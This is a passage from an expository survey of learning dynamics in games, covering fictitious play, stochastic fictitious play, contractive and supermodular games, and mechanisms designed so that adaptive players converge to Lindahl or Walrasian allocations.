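- **Nondegeneracy.** No two of a player's actions earn the same against any single action of the opponent.

The theorem establishes convergence only for players' beliefs, so their actions may never settle into equilibrium play. The matching game, in which both players earn 1 if their choices agree, meets all four conditions. Players who start at (0, 1) and break every tie by switching never match, yet their beliefs converge to the mixed equilibrium, as the theorem requires.

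To prove the theorem, suppose that beliefs never converge, so that the players keep switching forever.

1. With diminishing returns, a player has at most two best responses to any belief, and these are neighbours. Beliefs change less and less from round to round, so a player is almost indifferent at each late switch. Eventually all switches are between neighbouring actions.
2. Suppose player 1 switches from i to i + 1 while player 2 is playing j. Seeing j again is what made i + 1 overtake i, so i + 1 must earn more than i against j. Berger treats simultaneous switches separately. Unless play bounces between two profiles forever, as in the matching game, the switches generate an endless series of one-step improvements. There are finitely many profiles, so this series contains a cycle.
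3. No such cycle can exist. Berger takes this step from an earlier paper, but we can also see it by tracking the product i·j around the cycle. For each step from i to i + 1, taken while player 2 plays j, there is a step back from i + 1 to i, taken while player 2 plays some j′. By ordinal complementarities, j′ is below j. The step up raises the product by j and the step back lowers it by only j′. Player 2's steps also raise the product on balance, yet it must return to its initial value.

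Without diminishing returns, players can skip intermediate actions, and the pairing in step 3 fails. Berger (2004), in *Two More Classes of Games with the Fictitious Play Property*, proves that convergence still holds in small games where one player has three actions or both have four. *Preference graphs* (2025) explains that these games have an ordinal potential, a function that rises whenever a single player switches to a better action, so such switches cannot cycle, even if they skip intermediate actions.

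In 2008 Hahn published a proof that fictitious play converges in all two-player games with strategic complementarities, based on the idea that a player who reaches the highest action never leaves it. Berger showed that the proof fails because Hahn treats two consistent statements as contradictory in one lemma and relies on a misprinted index in another. In 2025 *Preference graphs* still described the result for small games as a restricted form of the conjecture, which it attributes to Milgrom and Roberts.

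### Adding noise to the choices

Fudenberg and Kreps introduced *stochastic fictitious play*, in which random shocks change the payoffs of a player's actions before each round. The player chooses the action whose expected payoff plus shock is highest. The choice looks random to an observer who cannot see the shocks, and its probabilities vary smoothly with the player's beliefs. With *logit* noise, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(payoff/η), where η measures the amount of noise.

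Because the choice probabilities vary smoothly with beliefs, they converge whenever beliefs do. Players whose beliefs approach a mixed equilibrium therefore actually randomise independently, so they cannot mismatch in every round as they can under ordinary fictitious play.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, study the process through its average motion. Let x list the frequencies of all players' past actions after t rounds, and let B(x) be the choice probabilities that these frequencies induce. The expected change in the next round is

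(B(x) − x)/(t + 1).

In the long run, the frequencies therefore behave like solutions of the differential equation ẋ = B(x) − x, with time measured by the logarithm of the number of rounds. Its rest points are the points where x = B(x), and they approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes.

If B is a contraction with modulus ξ in some norm, the distance to its only rest point shrinks at a rate of at least 1 − ξ, so stochastic fictitious play converges there. Enough noise can make B a contraction even if the original game has several equilibria. In the matching game with logit noise, the slope of a player's choice probability with respect to the opponent's is at most 1/(2η). For η above 0.5, B is therefore a contraction, and both players end up choosing each action with probability one half, although they would earn more at either pure equilibrium. With η = 0.25, there are three rest points,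 in which both players choose 1 with probability 0.02, 0.5 or 0.98. The contraction argument no longer applies, but play still converges to a rest point because the game is supermodular.

### Why noisy play converges in supermodular games

We call one mixed action higher than another if, for every k, it puts at least as much probability on the actions above k. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that in a supermodular game a player's noisy best response rises in this order when the opponents' mixed actions rise. This is because higher play by the opponents increases the payoffs of the player's higher actions relative to those of lower actions, so the player chooses the higher actions more often.

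The flow ẋ = B(x) − x therefore preserves order, meaning that a path that starts above another stays above it. A path that rises at first keeps rising, because its position a moment later is higher than its starting position and the flow preserves this order. Since probabilities are bounded, the path converges.

Cycles are still possible, but no point on a cycle can lie above another. If a path went from a point to a higher one, it would rise again over each later interval of the same length and could not return. Hofbauer and Sandholm use Hirsch's theorems on flows of this kind to show that paths converge to rest points from an open and dense set of starting points. The exceptions lie on at most countably many surfaces with one dimension fewer than the whole space, so a randomly chosen starting point is an exception with probability zero.

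In one of their examples, at least five players stand in a circle, and each earns 1 for matching the next player's choice between two actions. If the noise is small enough, there are two stable rest points, near the two pure equilibria, and an unstable one at which everyone plays each action with probability one half. A surface through the unstable point separates the starting points that lead to one stable point from those that lead to the other. Almost all paths that start on this surface approach a cycle within it. With five players and logit noise, this happens when η is below about 0.15.

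For stochastic fictitious play, Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that the process either approaches the set of rest points or ends up on one of the exceptional surfaces. They could rule out the surfaces only if there was a single rest point or the state had at most two dimensions. A path that starts on a surface stays there under the differential equation, and they could not rule out that the random process would also be drawn to it.

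Benaïm and Faure (2018), in *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games*, closed this gap. Their argument compares two effects near an unstable set:

- Every action has positive probability, so random choices push the frequencies in all directions. A single choice in round n moves them by about 1/n, and the combined effect of all later random deviations is of order 1/√n.
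- Whenever the number of rounds grows by a fixed factor, the flow multiplies any displacement away from the surface by a factor above 1.

In each such stretch of rounds, random shocks have at least a fixed positive probability of pushing play a distance of order 1/√n off the surface. The flow then carries play farther away, and the later shocks are probably too small to bring it back. Because this can happen in every stretch, play converges to the unstable set with probability zero. Earlier proofs of this kind required smoother surfaces than general results on monotone flows provide, so Benaïm and Faure needed an argument that works with less smoothness.

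Their theorem covers any finite number of players with finitely many ordered actions and strictly increasing differences. With probability one, the frequencies approach a totally ordered set of rest points, none of them linearly unstable. With logit noise, they converge to a single such point. The theorem does not require diminishing returns or limit the number of actions, so adding a little noise yields a much more general result than anyone has proved for ordinary fictitious play. The theorem does not determine which stable point the players will reach. In the matching game with η = 0.25, early random choices can lead them to either 0.02 or 0.98.

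### The other meaning of "contractive game"

In large populations, "contractive game" has a different meaning. Let x list the shares of agents who use each strategy, and let F(x) list the payoffs of the strategies. The game is contractive in the population sense if

(y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0 for all population states x and y.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, call these *stable games*, while Sandholm (2015) uses "contractive games" in a handbook chapter. For smooth payoffs, the condition means that when some agents switch from one strategy to another, the payoff to the strategy they join cannot increase by more than the payoff to the one they leave.

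Suppose drivers choose between two roads, and the payoff of each road is minus the share of drivers who use it. The left-hand side of the condition is then −|y − x|², so the game is contractive in the population sense. But the best-response map is not a contraction. If 60 percent of drivers take road 1, everyone's best response is road 2, and if they all then take road 2, everyone's best response becomes road 1.

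In the second game, the payoff of each option is the share of agents who choose it, as when people want to use the same software as others. The left-hand side of the population condition is now +|y − x|², so the condition fails. But with enough logit noise, the noisy best-response map is still a contraction. The table compares the two games under logit noise when 60 percent of agents start with option 1. In the third column, all agents respond simultaneously in each round. In the last column, the population adjusts gradually according to ẋ = B(x) − x.

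| Game and noise | Is B a contraction? | Share choosing option 1, all respond at once | Share choosing option 1, gradual adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two roads, η = 0.25 | No | Alternates between 0.02 and 0.98 | Converges to 0.5 |
| Two roads, η = 1 | Yes | Converges to 0.5 | Converges to 0.5 |
| Same software, η = 0.25 | No | Converges to 0.98 | Converges to 0.98 |
| Same software, η = 1 | Yes | Converges to 0.5 | Converges to 0.5 |

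A contracting best-response map limits the size of reactions in either direction, whereas the population condition allows reactions of any size as long as they oppose the change that caused them. With one population and two strategies, the population condition requires that a strategy's advantage not rise as more agents adopt it, which is the opposite of increasing differences.

Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that when agents interact only with members of other populations, the condition can hold only with equality, a case they call *null stable*. Zero-sum games between two populations are an example. The strict version requires interaction within a population, such as congestion. Rock-paper-scissors in a single population meets the condition if the gain from a win is at least as large as the loss from a defeat, and meets it strictly if the gain is larger.

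### Which evolutionary dynamics converge

If x* is an equilibrium, no population state y earns more than x* against the payoffs at x*, so (y − x*)·F(x*) ≤ 0. Adding the population condition gives

(y − x*)·F(y) ≤ 0.

A small move from y in the direction of the payoff vector F(y) therefore does not lead away from the equilibrium. However, agents who switch to better strategies rarely move the population exactly in this direction. Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a rule for rock-paper-scissors under which agents join above-average strategies, but join a strategy much less often when the one it beats is also earning well above average. Under this rule, the population always moves at an acute angle to the payoff vector, yet it cycles from many starting points.

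The missing condition is *integrability*, which requires the rates at which agents adopt the strategies to be the partial derivatives of a single function. This holds, for example, if the rate for each strategy depends only on how far its own payoff exceeds the average. The table lists the results Hofbauer and Sandholm prove or collect for six standard dynamics.

| Dynamic | How behaviour changes | Result in contractive population games |
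|---|---|---|
| Best response | Agents switch to a current best response | Converges to the set of equilibria |
| Logit | Agents switch to a noisy best response | Converges to a single rest point |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | Agents join above-average strategies, in proportion to the excess payoff | Converges to the set of equilibria |
| Smith | Agents compare two strategies and switch in proportion to the gain | Converges to the set of equilibria |
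| Replicator | A strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff above the average | Converges in strict games if all strategies are initially in use; may circle forever in null stable games |
| Projection | Shares follow the payoff vector as closely as possible | Converges in strict games; may circle forever in null stable games |

The proof also shows how fast the best-response dynamic converges. Let G be the difference between the highest available payoff and the average payoff. In a contractive population game with smooth payoffs, G falls at a rate of at least G, so it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t) and drops below one percent of its initial value within about 4.6 units of time.

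This speed does not carry over to ordinary fictitious play, which approximates the best-response dynamic on a logarithmic time scale but moves in discrete steps. If the approximation were exact, G would fall like one over the number of rounds, but Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono construct zero-sum games in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* where convergence can be far slower. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) proves that in certain zero-sum games beliefs never settle at a point, however the players break ties. They still approach the set of equilibria by Robinson's theorem, so they must drift within or along it. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that noisy choices, however, lead to convergence to a single rest point in every two-player zero-sum game.

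Supermodularity yields convergence results for fewer of these dynamics. Hofbauer and Sandholm note that all reasonable evolutionary dynamics preserve order in supermodular games with two strategies per player, but the replicator dynamic may not when there are three or more. Suppose strategy 3 currently earns less than strategy 2, and some agents move from 2 to 3. The population is now higher in the order, but strategy 3 grows more slowly than strategy 2, so the combined share of the two grows more slowly than before. Under noisy best responses, the growth of this combined share depends on its current size and on what the other populations do, not on how agents divide between strategies 2 and 3. The proof of convergence from almost every starting point relies on order being preserved, so it does not extend to the replicator dynamic, which may still converge.

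### Gradient rules

Players can also adjust their actions without computing a best response. Under a *gradient rule*, each player changes this action in proportion to its marginal payoff. Let g(m) list all players' marginal payoffs at the profile m. A game is *monotone* if g satisfies the inequality that F satisfies in a contractive population game. Hofbauer and Sandholm trace this condition to Rosen, whose uniqueness theorem uses the strict version. By the argument above, continuous gradient play in a monotone game never moves away from an equilibrium, and it moves steadily closer if the inequality is strict.

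In discrete rounds, the step size matters. Suppose that for some c > 0

(m − m′)·(g(m) − g(m′)) ≤ −c|m − m′|²,

and that marginal payoffs change by at most L times the straight-line distance between profiles. If players move from m to m + s·g(m), a step of size s multiplies squared distances by at most 1 − 2cs + L²s². The step is therefore a contraction whenever s is below 2c/L², even if the best-response map is not. In the Cournot game with four firms, where full best responses diverge, c = 1 and L = 5, which guarantees convergence for s below 0.08. The exact limit is 0.4, because a gradient step of size s moves each firm a fraction 2s of the way to its best response, and that fraction must stay below 0.8.

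Without a strict inequality, even small steps can fail to converge. If player 1 earns m₁m₂ and player 2 earns −m₁m₂, continuous gradient play circles around (0, 0). Steps of size s multiply the distance from (0, 0) by √(1 + s²) each round, so with s = 0.1 the distance doubles about every 140 rounds.

Gradient play also works well in supermodular games. If each player chooses a single number, increasing differences mean that a player's marginal payoff does not fall when the others raise their actions, so the continuous process preserves order. In the linear game with α = 2, it leads to (100, 100) if the players' initial actions have a positive sum and to (−100, −100) if the sum is negative. If the sum is zero, it leads to the unstable equilibrium at (0, 0), so gradient play converges from (1, −1), while the Cournot dynamic ends up alternating between two corners from the same start.

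### Regret-minimising rules

A player's *regret* for an action is the average payoff the player would have earned by always using that action, minus the average payoff the player actually earned. Under *regret matching*, a player chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets. As Sandholm reports, Hart and Mas-Colell proved that this rule brings all of the player's regrets to zero or below in the long run. If every player uses it, the distribution of past profiles converges to the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*, in which no player would gain by committing to a single action in advance.

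Other rules meet a stricter standard, under which players would not have done better by replacing any action they use often with another action every time they used it. The distribution of play then converges to the set of correlated equilibria in every finite game. In a supermodular game, correlated equilibria put probability only on actions between the smallest and largest equilibria, so the share of rounds with play outside that range tends to zero. If there is only one equilibrium, players use it in almost all rounds.

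Low regret in the ordinary sense guarantees less. Suppose two Cournot firms have no costs and face a price of 12 minus their total output. If their outputs alternate between (5, 3) and (3, 5), each firm earns 20 and 12 in turn, an average of 16. The best constant output against this rival is 4, which also earns 16 on average, so neither firm has any regret. Yet the firms never reach the equilibrium (4, 4), to which every adaptive dynamic converges.

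Total output, however, must approach its equilibrium level. With n firms, let dᵢ be firm i's output minus its equilibrium output, and let D be the sum of the dᵢ. In each round, firm i would have earned dᵢD more by producing its equilibrium output, provided that the price formula also applies when total output exceeds 12. Summed over all firms, these differences equal D². If average regrets vanish, so does the average of D², and the price is close to its equilibrium value in almost all rounds. This holds for any number of firms, including cases where best responses diverge.

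In the price duopoly with demand 12 − 2pᵢ + pⱼ, low regret also determines the individual prices. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the two prices and the equilibrium price of 4. The firms' combined gain from charging 4 instead, each taking the other's price as given, is

d₁² + d₂² + (d₁ − d₂)².

If each firm's average regret for the price of 4 is at most 0.01, the average of d₁² + d₂² is at most 0.02. Either price can then be more than 0.5 away from equilibrium in at most 8 percent of rounds, whatever rule the firms use.

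## Designing mechanisms that players can learn

In *mechanism design*, a designer chooses the rules of a game and can look for rules that lead players who only adapt to a good outcome. The main test case is a *public good*, such as street lighting, which everyone enjoys at the same level regardless of who pays for it.

Suppose four residents each value a level y of lighting at −½(y − 2)², and each unit costs κ = 4. An extra unit is worth about 2 − y to each resident and 4(2 − y) to all of them together. The efficient level is y = 1, where this total equals the cost of a unit. But no resident would buy any lighting alone, because a unit is worth at most 2 to them. A planner who knew these numbers could order the efficient amount, but if the planner has to ask, residents may understate how much they care and leave the cost to others.

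In a *mechanism*, each player sends a message, and rules fixed in advance use the messages to set the level y of the good and each player's payment. The messages are the actions of the resulting game. We assume preferences are *quasilinear*, so player i's payoff is a valuation vᵢ(y) minus the payment.

In a *Lindahl allocation*, each player faces a personal price per unit of a public good, all players want the same level of the good at their own prices, and the prices add up to its unit cost. In a *Walrasian allocation*, everybody faces the same price for a private good, and the total amount people want to buy at that price equals the total they want to sell. A mechanism implements these allocations if they are exactly what its equilibria produce, whatever the players' preferences. Hurwicz showed in 1979 that, under a mild continuity condition, designers who want equilibria that are efficient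 and leave nobody worse off than before have to aim for these allocations.

Hurwicz and Walker found mechanisms that implement Lindahl allocations. Players who don't know each other's preferences can't calculate the equilibrium and have to learn it, but both mechanisms are unstable under simple learning rules.

### Supermodularity as the design target

Several designers responded with mechanisms that converge under one particular rule. In *A family of supermodular Nash mechanisms implementing Lindahl allocations*, Chen (2002) used Milgrom and Roberts's theorem to aim for convergence under a whole class of rules. In Chen's mechanisms, each player sends two numbers, a contribution to the level of the good and a forecast of that level, and pays a penalty for inaccurate forecasts. With suitable parameters, all the messages are complements. Chen writes in *Supermodularity of Nash-Efficient Public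 Good Mechanisms* that no earlier mechanism for Lindahl allocations had this property.

*Supermodular mechanism design* (Mathevet, 2010) extended the approach to players who do not know each other's preferences. In one example, a planner chooses a level x for two agents who value it at θ₁x − x² and θ₂x + x²/2. Only agent i knows θᵢ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The efficient level is θ₁ + θ₂. Under the standard expected externality mechanism, both agents report their θ, and each receives a payment equal to the benefit that the other can expect from the report. Honesty is then an equilibrium. But if agent 1 expects agent 2 to overstate by some amount on average, it does best to understate by twice that amount, while agent 2 does best to copy agent 1's average error. Cournot play cycles when reports must lie between 0 and 1. If reports could take any value, average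 errors of (0.1, 0.1) would become (−0.2, 0.1), then (−0.2, −0.2), (0.4, −0.2) and (0.4, 0.4).

Mathevet pays agent i an extra ρᵢmᵢ(mⱼ − ½), where mᵢ is i's report and mⱼ is the other agent's. If the other agent is honest, mⱼ − ½ averages zero, so honesty remains an equilibrium. The payment raises agent 1's slope from −2 to ρ₁ − 2 and agent 2's from 1 to 1 + ρ₂. With ρ₁ = 2 and ρ₂ = 0, the game is supermodular and Cournot play reaches honesty in two rounds.

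Larger payments can do harm. With ρ₁ = 4, the slopes are 2 and 1, so the game is still supermodular, but honesty is unstable and two new equilibria appear, one in which both agents overstate and one in which both understate. Mathevet therefore looks for the weakest complementarities that make a game supermodular, because they give the smallest interval between the extreme equilibria.

### An unstable supermodular mechanism

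Healy and Mathevet argue that most other work on supermodular mechanisms overlooked this danger. Designers usually let messages be any real number, so the games are only open-supermodular and Milgrom and Roberts's theorem does not apply to them.

Healy and Mathevet's counterexample uses the lighting economy above. Each resident sends one number, and the level is y = m₁ + m₂ − m₃ − m₄. A parameter γ determines how strongly prices react to messages. With γ = 2, the prices per unit are:

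- 1 − 2(m₂ + m₄) for player 1 and 1 + 2(m₂ + m₄) for player 3;
- 1 − 2(m₁ + m₃) for player 2 and 1 + 2(m₁ + m₃) for player 4.

The prices always sum to 4, and no player can affect their own price. In equilibrium the messages are (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), the level is 1 and each player pays a price of 1, which is the Lindahl allocation.

Player 1 wants the level at which the value of another unit, 2 − y, equals the price. Solving for m₁ gives the best response

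m₁ = 1 + m₂ + m₃ + 3m₄.

All three slopes are positive, as are those of the other players, so the game is open-supermodular. But if all messages start at 0, Cournot play takes player 1 through

0, 1, −2, 7, −20, 61, −182, 547.

Player 2 follows the same path, and players 3 and 4 send the opposite numbers. The distance from equilibrium triples every round. Healy and Mathevet plot this divergence, but the slope formula in their working paper gives 1, 0 and 1 instead of 1, 1 and 3. With the formula's slopes, play from 0 would reach equilibrium in one round.

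The play diverges because each resident tries to correct the whole error alone, as the firms do in Cournot oligopoly. Four such corrections move the level to the other side of 1, three times as far away as before. Prices are not the cause, since m₂ + m₄ and m₁ + m₃ are always 0 on this path, so every resident faces the correct price of 1 and wants the correct level of 1. Changing γ therefore does not help, because it affects only the prices.

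### Penalties for disagreement

A penalty for disagreement can reduce this overshooting. In Groves and Ledyard's 1977 mechanism, the level of the good is the sum of the messages. Each of n players pays an equal share of the cost plus a penalty proportional to γ times the squared difference between their own message and the average of the others' messages. Each player also receives an amount that depends only on the others' messages. The equilibrium is efficient, but it can leave some players worse off than if they had not taken part.

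Suppose that player i's valuation is Aᵢy − Bᵢy² and that there are five players. The penalty in Groves and Ledyard's mechanism is (γ/2)·(4/5) times the squared difference, and the slope of i's best response with respect to the others' average message is

(2γ − 20Bᵢ)/(2γ + 5Bᵢ).

Without a penalty, the slope is −4, because each player tries to offset everything the other four do. As γ rises, matching the others matters more, and the slope approaches 1. The table shows the slopes for the lowest and highest values of Bᵢ in a laboratory experiment by Chen and Tang.

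| Penalty γ | Slope if B = 1 | Slope if B = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.57 | −3.76 |
| 10 | 0 | −2.33 |
| 30 | 0.62 | −1 |
| 50 | 0.76 | −0.43 |
| 80 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 260 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

The game passes the row test once γ exceeds 30 and is open-supermodular once γ reaches 80. Healy and Mathevet conclude that requiring supermodularity may be excessive. They find that in most public goods mechanisms with this kind of penalty, raising the penalty also makes the game contractive before it makes it supermodular. Van Essen had already shown that Chen's 2002 mechanism is contractive under the same parameter restrictions that make it supermodular. The mechanism is therefore stable, which supermodularity alone would not guarantee.

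Requiring supermodularity can also slow convergence. For values of B between 1 and 8, the largest absolute slope is smallest at γ ≈ 39, where it is 0.70. This guarantees that Cournot play cuts the error to one hundredth of its initial size within 13 rounds. At γ = 80, the largest slope is 0.85 and the guaranteed time rises to 29 rounds.

The penalty must also grow with the number of players. By the same calculation, n players with B = 8 pass the row test once γ exceeds 8n(n − 2)/(n − 1), which is about 792 for a hundred players. Muench and Walker pointed out in 1983 that this creates a problem in large economies, because the mechanism is highly unstable if the penalty is small, but a large penalty makes payoffs so flat that players may not reach equilibrium either.

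### Why one number per player is not enough

Groves and Ledyard's mechanism does not implement Lindahl allocations, because players may pay penalties in equilibrium. Healy and Mathevet prove that a smooth mechanism for Lindahl allocations cannot use penalties if each message is a single number and the range of possible preferences is rich enough.

When the other players' messages are fixed, changes in player i's message move the level of the good and i's payment along a curve. If the range of preferences is rich enough, every point on the curve is part of an equilibrium for some preferences. The slope at that point must equal i's Lindahl price, because otherwise i would move along the curve, and the payment must equal that price times the level of the good. The tangent at every point therefore passes through the origin, so the curve must be a straight line through the origin. Each player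 must in effect buy the good at a fixed price per unit that depends only on the others' messages.

Such a mechanism cannot be contractive. Suppose the level is the sum of the messages and player j adds one unit. If player i's price stays the same, i wants the old level back and subtracts a whole unit, so i's best response has a slope of −1. To bring the slope above −1, the increase in j's message must lower i's price, and the same must hold for every other player. But the prices sum to κ, and j's own price does not depend on j's message, so the others' prices cannot all fall.

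Healy and Mathevet's proof assumes that every slope in a contractive game is below 1 in absolute value. This is true for the usual distances but can fail if we rescale the messages. A direct calculation shows that rescaling would not help. Suppose the value of another unit to player i is aᵢ − by, with the same b for everybody. At a price qᵢ, player i wants the level (aᵢ − qᵢ)/b. Since the prices sum to κ, the average of these desired levels is the efficient level, y*. Each player tries to move the level from y to their desired level, so together they move it by n(y* − y). The error is therefore multiplied by −(n − 1) every round, whatever the price rule. With three or more players, Cournot play diverges unless the level is already efficient.

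No such mechanism, stable or not, exists for private goods. All players must face the same price, and no player may affect the price they face, so no player's message can affect it. A fixed price cannot balance supply and demand for every set of preferences. Reichelstein and Reiter first proved this result in 1988 by a different method.

### Limits on preferences

Longer messages do not help if valuations can be arbitrarily close to linear. When a player's price rises by 0.1, the level they want falls by 0.1/|v″|, where v″ is the second derivative of the valuation. The fall is 0.1 if v″ is −1, but 10 if v″ is −0.01. Healy and Mathevet show that no mechanism for Lindahl or Walrasian allocations can be contractive for all preferences if v″ can come arbitrarily close to zero. They therefore assume that v″ always lies between −η and −1/η for some known number η. The planner needs η to set the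 parameters, so the planner must already know a good deal about the players' preferences.

Dropping quasilinear preferences creates a more basic problem. Jordan proved in 1986 that for every well-behaved mechanism that implements Walrasian allocations, some preferences give a single Walrasian allocation but an unstable equilibrium. The result covers a wide class of continuous-time learning rules, and Kim extended it to public goods in 1987. According to Healy and Mathevet, Jordan remarks that the proof depends on how widely the second derivatives of preferences can vary, and Healy and Mathevet's assumption limits that variation.

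### A contractive mechanism for public goods

Healy and Mathevet's solution is to ask each player for two numbers. The n players stand in a circle. Player i sends a request rᵢ for the level of the good and a guess sᵢ about the next player's request, scaled by a factor γ. The rules have two further parameters, the unit cost κ and a positive number δ:

- The level y is the average of the requests.
- Player i's price per unit is κ/n + δ[(n − 1)sᵢ₋₁ − γ Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ].
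- Player i also pays a penalty of ½(sᵢ − γrᵢ₊₁)² + (δ/2)(sᵢ₋₁ − γrᵢ)².

The first part of the penalty makes γrᵢ₊₁ the best guess. The second part encourages player i to make a request that matches the previous player's guess. In equilibrium all guesses are correct, so nobody pays a penalty, the prices sum to κ and the outcome is the Lindahl allocation.

The guesses avoid the impossibility result because the prices have to sum to κ only when the guesses are correct. During learning, the prices can all fall together. When player j raises their request, everyone else's price falls immediately, which makes the others less inclined to offset the increase. Player j's own price rises only later, when the previous player in the circle updates their guess.

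The simplest choice is γ = (n − 1)/n. Guesses then have no effect on requests, because a higher guess raises the player's price but also raises the request that avoids the penalty, and the two effects cancel. Any δ above η/(n − 1) then makes the mechanism contractive. With four residents and γ = ¾, for example, δ = 1 works for any valuations with v″ between −3 and −⅓. In the lighting economy, the best responses are

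rᵢ = 0.4 + 0.2 Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ and sᵢ = 0.75rᵢ₊₁.

The table compares Cournot play with that in the unstable mechanism. All messages start at 0, and the efficient level is 1.

| Round | Level with one number per player | Level with two numbers per player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −8 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 28 | 0.78 |
| 5 | −80 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 244 | 0.92 |
| 7 | −728 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 2,188 | 0.97 |

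With these parameters, the mechanism is also open-supermodular. With a slightly smaller γ and a suitable δ, it is contractive but not open-supermodular. Healy and Mathevet verify that payoffs are concave in each player's two numbers, so convergence extends to fictitious play.

A wider range of possible preferences slows convergence. If η is 10 instead of 3, δ must exceed 10/3. Four residents whose valuations have v″ = −0.1 then need about 345 rounds of Cournot play to cut the error to one hundredth. Healy and Mathevet's theorem guarantees convergence for every finite η, but the guarantee has little practical use if the planner knows very little about preferences.

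Planners can apply the mechanism separately to several public goods if each player's valuation is a sum of one term per good. If the goods are complements or substitutes, changing the amount of one changes how much players want of the others, and contraction for each good separately no longer guarantees stability.

### Balancing the budget while players learn

Payments cover the cost in equilibrium but may fall short before play reaches it. In round 2 of the example, lighting at level 0.4 costs 1.6, while the residents pay only 0.52 in total. Over the whole path the shortfalls add up to about 5, which is more than the cost of one round of lighting at the efficient level. From other starting points there may be a surplus.

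Healy and Mathevet correct this imbalance by adding to each player's payment a term that depends only on the other players' messages. Players cannot affect their own term, so it leaves their best responses unchanged, and it is zero in equilibrium. The correction is possible because the imbalance is a sum of pieces that each depend on the messages of at most three players. With enough players, the mechanism can assign each piece to a player whose message does not affect it.

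Healy and Mathevet state the result for five or more players, but their formula for public goods also works for four. In round 2 of the example, each resident pays an extra 0.27, which covers the missing 1.08 exactly. The stable mechanisms of Chen and Van Essen do not balance the budget out of equilibrium.

### A contractive mechanism for private goods

The mechanism for Walrasian allocations also uses requests and guesses. Player i's net purchase of the good is their request minus the average of the others' requests, so purchases and sales always balance. The price is

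qᵢ = (1/δ)(sᵢ₋₁ + γ Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ),

and player i pays a penalty of (sᵢ − γrᵢ₊₁)² for an inaccurate guess. Only differences between requests affect who trades what, so the sum of the requests is free to determine the price. When the guesses are correct, everybody faces the same price, γ/δ times that sum. Before then prices may differ, and payments need a correction similar to the one for public goods.

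If the others all raised their requests by one unit and prices stayed the same, player i would also raise theirs by one unit to keep the same purchase. But the higher requests raise prices, so i wants to buy less and raises their request by less than one unit. The mechanism is contractive if γ lies between 1/(n − 1) and 1 and δ exceeds γη(n − 1). For example, with five players, γ = ½, η = 2 and δ = 5, the absolute slopes of a player's request sum to at most 0.9.

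This mechanism is not supermodular for any parameters. If player i raises their request, the previous player's guess rises, which raises i's price and lowers i's next request. This loop contains exactly one negative slope, so reversing the order on some of the messages cannot make the game supermodular. Requiring supermodularity would therefore rule out a mechanism that is stable under all ABR dynamics.

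### Players who communicate through a network

In the mechanisms above, each player's payment depends on everybody's messages. Sinha and Anastasopoulos design contractive mechanisms for private and public goods in which an agent's allocation and payment depend only on its own message and those of its neighbours in a network. An agent cannot observe the demands of distant agents, although the total allocation depends on them.

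In the private-goods version with a single good, each of N agents sends their own demand and an estimate of every agent's demand, including their own. They pay a penalty if their estimate of a neighbour's demand differs from ξ times that demand, where ξ is slightly below 1. For a more distant agent, the target is ξ times the estimate sent by the next agent on the path to that agent. Demands pass through the network from neighbour to neighbour and shrink by a factor of ξ at each step. The allocation rule divides by the appropriate power of ξ to recover the original demand.

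Copying an estimate exactly would have a slope of 1, so ξ has to be below 1 for the game to be contractive. But dividing by powers of ξ magnifies errors. With ξ = 0.9, an estimate that has been multiplied by ξ eight times has to be scaled back up by a factor of about 2.3, which magnifies any error in it by the same factor. The designer therefore has to keep ξ close enough to 1 to limit these errors over the longest paths in the network, and choose δ, which again scales the prices, to suit that ξ.

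Long paths also slow learning, as in the paper's simulations of a binary tree. A full binary tree of 31 agents has paths of up to eight links, so news from one end can take several rounds to affect the other. Each agent has to send 32 numbers even for a single good. The design balances the budget in equilibrium but does not ensure balance while agents learn.

Later work has continued both lines of research. Healy and Jain generalised Groves and Ledyard's mechanism in 2017, and Wei and Anastasopoulos published a mechanism for managing demand in energy communities in 2021.

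### Other ways to make equilibrium learnable

Designers can aim for properties other than supermodularity and contraction. Sandholm uses payments to turn congestion problems into potential games. Healy and Mathevet note that this is usually impossible when the levels of public and private goods can vary continuously and preferences are diverse. Abreu and Matsushima's 1992 mechanism is dominance solvable and can approximate almost any outcome rule as closely as the designer likes, but the messages must grow longer without limit as the approximation improves.

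In *Implementation in Adaptive Better-Response Dynamics*, Cabrales and Serrano (2007) study players who revise their messages one at a time. In each round, one randomly chosen player may switch to any message that leaves them no worse off, even if it is not a best response. Cabrales and Serrano prove that a mechanism can ensure play always ends at the outcome a rule selects only if the rule is *quasimonotonic*. Suppose the rule selects an outcome x. If preferences change, but everything that was strictly worse than x for each player remains strictly worse for that player, the rule must still select x. Otherwise play could settle at x and stay there after the change, because no player would have a new reason to switch messages.

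With at least three players, quasimonotonicity is also sufficient if the rule always gives everybody at least a little of each good. In the mechanism that proves this, every player reports all players' preferences and an allocation. If all the reports agree and the allocation is the one the rule selects for the reported preferences, the players receive it. If only one player disagrees, that player cannot gain when the others' report is true. In all other cases everybody receives nothing. *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics*, a later version of the paper, refines these results into conditions that are both necessary and sufficient.

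This approach covers many more outcome rules than Lindahl and Walrasian allocations, and it does not require quasilinear preferences. But when several players disagree, no single change of message can make anybody worse off than receiving nothing, so the players change their messages at random until nearly all of them agree. As with Hart and Mas-Colell's random search, convergence is certain in the long run but may take far too long to be useful, and the players may receive nothing in the meantime.

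## Laboratory tests of the two conditions

A clean test of either condition would change the slopes of best responses and nothing else. Most experiments instead raise a penalty for disagreement between players, which changes the slopes but also increases how much players lose by making mistakes. We then have to separate the two effects, which is easier in some designs than in others.

### Below, at and above the supermodular threshold

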